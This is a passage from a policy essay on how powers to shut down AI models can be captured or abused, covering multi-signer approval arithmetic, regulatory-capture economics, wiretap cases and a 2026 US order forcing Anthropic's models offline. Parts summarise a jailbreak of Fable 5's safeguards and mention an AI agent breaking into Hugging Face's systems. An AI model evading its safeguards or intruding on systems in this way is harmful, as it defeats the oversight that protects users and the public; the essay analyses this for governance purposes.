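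A public record of orders, with their reasons and signers, helps victims and courts reverse misuse. To reduce the protection lost when the controller fails to act, the record also has to include requests the controller refused and incidents it did not act on. Some details could help attackers, so publication may have to wait, but the law should set the date.

Outside review makes decisions easier to reverse if the reviewer can overturn them. The European Union has a weaker version, in which the European Commission must review a draft law if national parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks that the matter should be left to member states. The Commission may still keep the draft. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because national governments didn't support it, and did not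 accept the parliaments' objections. A reviewer with binding power would be more useful, but there would also be more reason to capture it.

A control's default state determines who suffers when nobody acts. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes banning certain government uses of AI unless Congress passes a law approving the particular system. That default limits added power, because the government has to win approval for a new capability. If the same default applied to private systems, anyone who captured the approval process could block them by withholding permission. Someone who expects officials to abuse their power might therefore ban new government uses by default but allow most private computing, with exceptions for the most dangerous training runs.

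### The arithmetic of several signers

Suppose a captor has a 10% chance of winning over any one signer, whether by bribery, threats or a stolen key. A control with one signer then has a 10% chance of capture. If a control needs three signers out of five, and the captor wins or loses each one independently, the chance of winning at least three is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086,

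or about 0.86%. The terms cover the cases in which the captor wins exactly three, four and five signers. There are ten ways to pick three signers out of five, and five ways to pick four.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a captor can give approval | Chance that a captor can block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
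| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The effect of requiring unanimous approval depends on whether systems run or stop by default. If all three signers must approve a shutdown, a captor has only a 0.1% chance of being able to shut down a critic, but a 27.1% chance of being able to protect a friend's dangerous model, because one captured signer can block the shutdown. Under a scheme like the one proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, systems stop unless all three signers keep renewing their permission. The captor then has a 0.1% chance of being able to keep something dangerous running, which takes all three signers, and a 27.1% chance of being able to stop everything, which takes only one. Madison similarly worried that a president with an absolute veto over laws might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary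 ones.

Under the earlier decision rule, a 10% chance of capture justifies a control only if the added harm is less than nine times the benefit. At 0.86%, the limit rises to about 116 times. Adding four signers achieves this only if all five are independent. If they all answer to one government, the risk returns to about 10%. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, five commissioners at a typical US agency come close to that arrangement. A designer would have to look for signers elsewhere, such as in courts, state governments, companies or foreign countries, and check who appoints and pays them.

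Signers with different employers can still fail together if they rely on the same information. A secretive central bank may still have to answer to a legislature, so one check can work when another fails. Rost argues that such checks would fail together if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on people being able to judge what it does. An ordinary shutdown switch could have a similar weakness. Suppose all five signers rely on one technical agency for evidence, and a captor has a 2% chance of controlling the agency and can then fool every honest signer. The risk of capture when three of five must sign rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%, and adding signers cannot bring it below 2%. This is a good reason to give signers their own experts, as Asterisk recommends for Congress.

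### What divided control costs

Requiring several signatures slows emergency action. Suppose each signer has a 10% chance of being unreachable when a shutdown is urgent, in addition to the 10% chance of capture. A shutdown that needs all three of three signers then fails about 47% of the time. One that needs three of five fails about 5% of the time, compared with 19% for a single controller, so spare signers can make a control more dependable as well as safer. But if a model can do its damage in ten minutes, even three signers who respond quickly may be too late. One compromise is to let a single official order a short stop that lapses unless other signers confirm it within a day, though a captor could still use that day to cut off a newspaper on the eve of an election.

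Signers can deadlock even if none of them is corrupt. The surest way to make them independent is to choose people with different interests, who will often disagree about whether an emergency is real. Brennan and Buchanan accept a similar drawback in their own field, where a balanced-budget rule would also restrain a well-meaning government in a recession. Asterisk concedes that spreading authority can slow down a future administration with good policies, but prefers that risk while AI is still new.

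Signers may also collude. If two of the five always act together, and a captor has a 10% chance of winning the pair, the risk of capture when three of five must sign rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%. Economists have modelled collusion among divided regulators, and Hume described a force that weakens it. In his account, the House of Commons could have taken all power, but the Crown had so many offices to give away that enough members sided with it to prevent this. Farrant and Paganelli read this as one kind of selfishness defeating another. An AI law could copy the idea by paying and protecting any signer who exposes a plot, but a captor can also offer honest signers a reward for changing sides.

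Another objection is that distrust makes people less trustworthy. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argues that rules must be strict enough to deter exploitation but should also convey trust in citizens and politicians. A later paper, *In defense of knavish constitutions*, counters that politics creates knaves under any constitution, and that having guardrails promotes virtue more than lacking them. For a group of signers, carelessness is probably a more likely problem, because each may assume the others have checked the evidence. Requiring each signer to write down their own reasons would help, but it would take more time.

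## How often control powers are captured, and whether dividing them helps

Nobody has measured how often captors take over powers like those AI controls would create, so a figure such as a 10% chance of winning over a signer is an assumption. Economists have worked out what makes capture more or less likely when the captor is an industry. Telephone wiretapping offers some evidence about other captors, because governments have for decades required or encouraged companies to build access into their networks.

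### Why small groups get the rules they want

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as something an industry might want. A state can help or hurt almost any business by forbidding or requiring things and by taking or giving money. His thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

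Stigler's explanation depends on how gains and costs are spread. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors earns five firms a total of $100 million a year and costs 100 million customers $1.50 each. Society loses a net $50 million a year. But each firm gains $20 million on average, enough to pay for a large team of lobbyists, while the hour a customer would spend writing to a legislator is probably worth more than $1.50. In an essay on Stigler's theory, Coglianese adds that voters have little reason to learn about such a rule, which makes it hard for them to punish the politicians who supported it.

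The same logic suggests that an official who misuses an AI control is likely to meet less opposition for leaving a dangerous model running than for a wrongful shutdown, even where leaving it running does more harm. A newspaper that an official cuts off bears all the harm and has strong reason to fight. When an official leaves a friend's dangerous model running, millions of people each face a small extra risk, and none of them has much reason to go to court.

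### The price of an agency's silence

Stigler's theory explains why an industry wants to influence its regulator, but explains less about what happens inside the agency. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models an agency that knows something the politicians who oversee it don't.

In the model, Congress pays a monopoly to produce something and wants to pay as little as possible. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and claim it found nothing.

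If the agency proves that costs are low, Congress pays the firm just enough to cover them. If the agency reports nothing, Congress has to allow for high costs, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference between the payment and its actual costs. That difference is the firm's stake, S, in the agency's silence, and the firm would give up any amount less than S to keep the agency silent.

Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, however. A bribe may land both sides in prison, and an official would usually prefer cash to an expensive dinner. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ measures the waste. If Congress pays the agency a bonus b for reporting proof of low costs, the firm has to replace that bonus to buy silence. Collusion is unprofitable when

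(1 + λ) × b ≥ S.

With a stake of $30 million and λ = 0.5, the bonus must be at least $20 million. Tougher rules against favours could raise λ to 2, which would cut the bonus to $10 million. Congress could instead reduce the stake. If the firm stood to gain only $12 million from silence, a bonus of $8 million would be enough with λ still at 0.5.

Laffont and Tirole show that Congress should somewhat reduce what a firm can gain by capturing the agency. It does so by giving a firm that reports high costs weaker incentives to cut them, so a low-cost firm gains less from pretending its costs are high. The drawback is that whenever the agency finds nothing, a high-cost firm is less efficient, produces less and charges more.

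Bonuses look unworkable for an AI regulator. If a developer would lose $5 billion from a shutdown, and λ is 1, the agency's staff would need a reward of $2.5 billion for reporting the test result that triggers it. Reducing the stake is more practical. A developer has less to gain by hiding a bad result if the law begins with a repair order or a temporary slowdown than if closure is the only remedy. Lawmakers could also raise λ, for example by barring officials from later jobs in the industry, but Laffont and Tirole warn that such bans are costly where industries compete for scarce expertise, as AI companies do.

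Besides bribes, their list of favours includes future employment, personal friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and a tacit promise not to criticise the agency in public. They describe actual collusion as probably only the "tip of the iceberg", because the rules that governments adopt to prevent it have a larger effect. In their model, Congress sets the rewards so that nobody pays a bribe, yet the threat of bribery still makes regulation worse. A low count of proven bribes is therefore weak evidence that nobody is trying to capture an agency.

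In the model, lobbies with opposite aims can reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. The firm wants Congress uninformed so that it can keep its surplus. Local residents who dislike the firm's pollution also want Congress uninformed, because a high-cost firm then produces less. Giving the residents more influence therefore raises the firm's surplus. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the government can't close the firm. If it can, stronger residents may well hurt the firm, so a shutdown power changes which groups can help each other.

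The weakest assumption for AI controls is that Congress wants what is good for society. Laffont and Tirole call this "clearly an oversimplification". They add that if nobody in the system is benevolent, limiting the regulators' authority from the start may be better. People who oppose building central controls hold a similar position.

### When two regulators are harder to buy than one

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing oversight between two regulators can help prevent a firm from buying their silence, even if both are corruptible. Each regulator sees only part of the information about the firm. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that a "Chinese wall" between the regulators makes each corrupt deal harder to strike, because neither knows what the other has found.

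Suppose an official has found evidence that would cost a firm $30 million. The official's silence is worth up to $30 million to the firm if no other regulator has found anything damaging, but nothing if another regulator is about to publish similar evidence. The firm may know which is true, and it has a reason to claim that the evidence is coming out anyway. An official who asks for too much gets no deal, and one who asks for little may decide the bribe isn't worth the risk of prison. A single regulator with all the evidence would know exactly how much to charge.

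Laffont and Martimort prove their result only for bribe offers that the firm accepts whatever its hidden characteristics are, such as whether its costs are low or high. The officials must also be kept from sharing information, because two officials who share it can together demand as large a bribe as one official could.

Hiriart and colleagues studied dividing oversight over time, between an inspector who checks a dangerous plant before any accident and an investigator who looks into it afterwards. Both can discover whether the firm took proper care. Their argument assumes that larger bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If the difficulty grows with the square of the amount, one secret payment of $10 million is twice as hard to hide as two of $5 million. An official who handles both stages can spread the payments across them. With separate officials, the firm has to bribe the inspector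 knowing that an independent investigator may later uncover both the negligence and the bribe.

Canada's Department of Transport once wrote the aviation safety rules, licensed the airlines, ran the airports and investigated the crashes, so it was often examining its own failures. The government eventually gave investigations to a separate board. For the same reason, a body that approves an AI model before release should not also decide whether the approval was a mistake.

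Some evidence suggests that investors expect dividing a regulator's powers to reduce capture. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, an economics discussion paper, examines the splitting of one US maritime agency into two. It reports strong evidence that investors saw the split as bad for ocean shipping companies, and some evidence that exporting industries, which pay for shipping, benefited. Both results would be expected if the single agency had favoured the shipping companies too much. But the paper covers only one reorganisation, and share prices reflect what investors expected the new agencies to do rather than what the agencies did.

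Dividing control powers can also backfire. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's concluding chapter to a book on preventing capture, discusses political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on very complicated industries such as finance. In McCarty's account, the regulator is honest but doesn't understand the industry well enough to regulate it without the industry's help. Dividing a small staff of experts between two agencies then leaves each agency more dependent on the companies. AI is probably similar, since few people can judge a frontier model's test results and most of them work for developers.

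Several corrupt officials may also do more damage than one. Hiriart and colleagues cite research by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe and the total becomes excessive. An AI company that needs approval from three offices could face three demands. Hiriart and colleagues think this result may fit countries with weak institutions, but they object that the research takes the amount at stake as given, whereas a well-designed system would reduce that amount.

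In all these models, the captor is a regulated firm that has to make a deal with each official. A president who can dismiss both regulators doesn't need to bargain and can order them to hand over their files.

### How much capture the record shows

Stigler's thesis became so familiar that people began to see capture behind most regulatory failures. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that many such claims rely on an appealing anecdote. For example, writers have long cited an 1892 letter as proof that the railways captured the new federal railway commission. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it would come to share the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

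Other claims of capture infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. When large textile firms stoped asking for changes to a standard on cotton dust, an economist concluded that they liked how it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules can also last because of inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American law. Historians had long blamed established broadcasters for the 1927 decision not to open more of the radio spectrum, but a chapter in the book found essentially no evidence of improper influence, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

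Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter standard. Their definition, quoted in Wallach's review of the book, requires that regulation "consistently or repeatedly" serve the industry instead of the public, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove capture, an investigator should first state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. The investigator should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring about this change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

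This standard, which requires evidence of intent, would be useful in judging AI controls. A regulator that leaves a dangerous model running may be captured, but it may also be short of staff or wrong about the danger. A competent captor hides its intent, though, so an investigator who waits for proof may identify the capture too late to protect anyone.

Moss and Carpenter also separate weak capture, which leaves a regulation less useful but still worth having, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and ordinary costs of 40, and having no rule is worth zero. If capture reduces the rule's value by 30, it is still worth 30. If capture reduces it by 70, the rule is worth −10, and the government should fix or abolish it. Moss and Carpenter found little credible evidence of strong capture and suspect it is rare, partly because courts, the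 press and public consultation already limit it.

That is encouraging, but it covers only American agencies and mostly industry captors. When an industry captures a safety rule, the usual loss is the protection the rule would have given, so C is seldom much larger than B. A political captor can use a shutdown power to do new harm, so C can be much larger than B. Politics also affected agencies in the book's own cases. A study of mine safety found that political appointees changed how inspectors enforced the law, beyond any influence from the mining industry.

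### Industry influence on AI policy

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They approached no one who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy, then asked what was missing and which mattered most in AI. The final list has 15 mechanisms.

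| Type of influence | Mechanisms | Interviews citing them, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | Advocacy 13; obstruction 1 |
| Shaping incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the "revolving door" of jobs between industry and government | Donations and gifts 4 |
| Control of information | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | Agenda-setting 15; information management 9 |
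| Shared culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | |
| Influence through others | Capture of academics; capture of private regulators such as auditors; public relations; capture of the media | Academics 10 |

The most cited mechanism is agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, or supplying the measurements and standards they adopt. Information management means choosing which facts officials see. Both can work without a corrupt official, and both fit McCarty's concern about regulators who depend on industry for expertise.

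Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, the danger that dominates public argument about AI licences. One interviewee thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Moss and Carpenter see the same pattern elsewhere and think pressure to weaken regulation is now considerably more common than attempts to expand it.

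The counts measure how often experts mentioned a mechanism, not how much it changes policy. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some answers. When Wei and colleagues did the interviews, no American, British or EU rules on general-purpose AI were in force, so the experts could not have seen such rules enforced badly. Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if an industry causes it, so their data would not include a president cutting off a critic's AI service.

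### Three cases of built-in access

Wiretapping systems resemble AI switches more closely than railway commissions do. With both wiretaps and AI switches, a government asks private companies to build a power into their equipment for lawful use only, and then has to keep everyone else from using it.

The Clipper chip was an attempt to divide control over access to encrypted calls. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to protect telephone calls from ordinary eavesdroppers while letting the government decrypt them. The administration split a copy of each chip's key into two parts, neither of which revealed anything without the other. It gave the parts to two escrow agents, who would hold them until an investigator showed legal authority to use the key.

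The two agents were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, and an office of the Treasury. Splitting each key between them protected well against a dishonest clerk or a burglar. If a captor had an independent 10% chance of getting each part, the chance of getting both would be 1%. But both agents answered to the president, so against a president willing to break the rules, two agents gave little more protection than one. The Justice Department's procedures for releasing keys also stated that they created no rights for the people under surveillance, so someone whose key was released improperly could not use the violation to have the evidence thrown out. A mistaken release was also hard to undo, because the key could unlock any recorded call made with that chip, including old ones.

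Nobody found out how well the split would have held, because few customers bought the telephones and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a product whose keys were held in Washington. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze also showed that users could defeat the escrow feature and still keep the encryption, so the people the police most wanted to hear could have avoided being overheard. The chip maker Nvidia now cites Clipper as a warning against switches in AI hardware.

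In the Greek case, intruders turned an interception system against the government. From about the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005, they listened to the mobile phones of around a hundred people, including the prime minister, senior ministers and campaigners. According to *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, the intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's network that switched on wiretapping functions built into the equipment for police use. The company had not installed the companion system for managing and recording lawful taps, so its staff had no record that might have exposed the unauthorized ones.

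Vodafone learned of the taps only because the hidden software interfered with text messages and customers complained. It then removed the software quickly, which warned the intruders and spoiled the best chance of tracing them. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence. The intruders had exploited an interception power that the Greek authorities had not yet begun to use on that network. A government that builds an AI switch only for emergencies would likewise have to guard it as carefully as one in daily use.

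The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American carriers to make their networks ready for court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese government, had broken into several of the largest carriers. By December the White House had counted at least nine victims. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China denied involvement.

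The wiretapping law is only partly to blame for this. A hacker deep inside a telephone network can steal call records whether or not the network has a system for lawful taps. The power added by the tap system was narrower but valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because a list of surveillance targets can reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching. The federal cybersecurity agency responded by advising officials at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which neither hackers nor a phone company can read in transit. Thirty years earlier, the government had promoted Clipper because it feared encryption it could not read.

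Both intrusions also bypassed the people whose approval the law required. A rule that three judges must sign every wiretap would not have stopped either one, because the intruders didn't seek approval. Dividing control protects against an intruder only if the equipment won't operate without every approval and the intruder can't change the equipment.

An intruder who used an AI switch to stop a model would be easier to detect than one who installed a wiretap. A good wiretap leaves no sign that the victim can notice, and the Greek one lasted for months, whereas a company knows at once when its model stops. The intruder might therefore be able to use the switch only once before engineers investigate. But one use might be enough during a war, and if the intruder only slowed the model for a single customer, people might mistake the slowdown for a fault.

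### Why the cases give no rate

These cases show that particular safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. Writers remember them because they went wrong, and rarely write about an interception system that the police used lawfully for thirty years. Clipper should not count as a capture, since no one is known to have misused its keys.

That leaves two captures, and the rate depends on how many systems they came from. Two captures in 100 system-years of operation (ten systems running for ten years, for example) would be a rate of about 2% a year, while two in 10,000 system-years would be 0.02%. Governments don't publish the actual number of system-years. The true rate would also be higher if other captures have stayed secret, as the Greek one might have if the text messages had arrived.

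Even so, small yearly risks add up over the decades that a control may last. If the chance of capture is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one capture in n years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The rates in the table are assumptions.

| Chance of capture each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
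| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

If a country has three separate controls, each with an independent 3% annual risk of capture, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be captured within twenty years. In practice the risks would not be independent or constant. One election could give the same people all three controls, and a decade without capture under friendly governments is weak evidence of what will happen at the next change of power.

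Years without a capture are still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of capture is equally likely to be 0.3% or 10%. After ten years without a capture, the chance that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to about 26%. This holds only if people would have noticed a capture, which is another reason to publish a record of how officials use a control.

How long a capture lasts also matters. If a captor has a 3% chance of taking a control each year, and the public has a 25% chance of winning it back in each later year, then in the long run captors will hold it for 3 ÷ (3 + 25), or about 11%, of the time. Dividing control so that the yearly risk falls to 1% would cut this to about 4%. Keeping the risk at 3% but removing every captor after one year would cut it to about 3%. Quick removal can therefore help as much as reducing the risk of capture by two-thirds,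 as long as the captor does no permanent damage in that year and can't use the control to prevent removal.

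## Government orders to shut down a model

In June 2026 the US government for the first time forced a company to take a frontier model offline. The department that issued the order ended it after 18 days. Whether this was a capture depends on the government's motives, which remain in dispute. Officials used export law roughly for its purpose if they wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreign spies, but not if they wanted to punish a company that had defied them. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would give another department a power designed for such cases.

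### How the June order worked

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards that blocked requests likely to help an attacker. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody there had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

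Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials, during a call about another subject, that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. But Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials, and their interests are unknown.

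At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company. Anthropic did not comply. It received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

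Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

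Both grounds relied on a strained reading of the law. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but Anthropic chose to negotiate.

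On June 26 a second letter allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the jailbreak as unlocking the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios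 that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and the company had received evidence only verbally.

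Amazon's researchers had used Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

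On the narrow technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the tests. The government did not publish its evidence, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the order is unpublished too. The government may have known of something worse that it could not reveal. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an official is honestly relying on secret evidence or is acting out of hostility without any, and if the order gives no details, even the company has to guess.

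In response to government pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests are right, the stricter safeguard prevented little that an attacker couldn't do with another model.

### Whether the government spared comparable models

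Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. But The Information reported that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other developers, according to a summary Digital Today published the day after the order. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

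Ten days after the order, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The White House did not respond when Axios asked about it (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). In a letter that CyberScoop covered, security researchers pointed out that the restrictions also left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which could find and repair flaws about as well.

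One benchmark can't show that two models are equally dangerous, since reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding several new ones and combining them into an attack. The government could also have argued that a model for security professionals needs less restriction than one on general release. That argument might justify controlling Fable 5, but hardly Mythos 5, which was already limited to selected organisations.

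The history between Anthropic and the government makes a political motive plausible. Anthropic was still disputing the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order by writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection between the order and that dispute. The government also had more ordinary reasons for mistrust. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

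In late June the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, and OpenAI agreed. The government may therefore have treated the two companies differently because one agreed and the other refused. An honest regulator also has to get tougher with a company that refuses a reasonable request. But if refusing leads to a shutdown, someone who has captured the regulator can use the same power to make companies agree to unreasonable requests.

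### What a captor could learn from June

The order gave the government a power it otherwise lacked. Officials had spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic did so less than five hours after the letter. The government didn't need a technical switch, because Anthropic's engineers turned the models off once Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. The whole process, including Jassy's call, took little more than a day, so speed is not a strong argument for a new law unless the danger unfolds within hours.

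The order could target a company but not individual users, which made it hard to keep in place. It affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered foreign staff at American companies and security specialists in allied countries. Access to Mythos became a major subject at that month's G7 summit. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government was undermining its own programme to sell American AI abroad. The order's breadth probably helped to end it, because so many powerful people wanted the models back.

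The government's second letter then restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, but not to anyone else. A captor could likewise cut off everyone and then readmit its allies, who would have less reason to complain about the remaining ban. Anthropic has also updated its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. With that information, the company could obey a future order against foreigners without cutting off most of its American customers. But many of the people who could put pressure on the government at home would then have less reason to do so.

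The shutdown reduced protection because defenders lost the tool that Anthropic had given them to repair their software, while attackers could still use other models, including Chinese open-weight ones that were starting to show similar abilities. Even Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access, although some of them might have helped to fix the jailbreak.

Commerce reversed the order fairly quickly, but only after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside official testers, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its threat reports. Most of this would be useful to an honest safety agency. But the commitments outlast the order, and the threat of another order remains. Bove (2026),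 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off its models at will. A person familiar with the case told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

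Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23. The public draft dates from July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). Judging by the description in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the introduced bill keeps the draft's thresholds, reporting deadline, penalties and exemption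 for testing. Twelve House members, two of them Republicans, had joined as cosponsors by October 19, and the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair that month, and he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement excludes the newest models. Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted, and it had earned nothing in 2025. A company could argue that the law does not cover a new model for up to a year after it goes on sale, or longer if sales are slow.

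The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap, because the draft before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year. The dollar amounts are therefore only a starting point. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, national security needs, what the systems can do, and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. The Secretary needs this flexibility because computing costs fall and dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, but a captor could use it to cover a critic's company or exempt a friend's.

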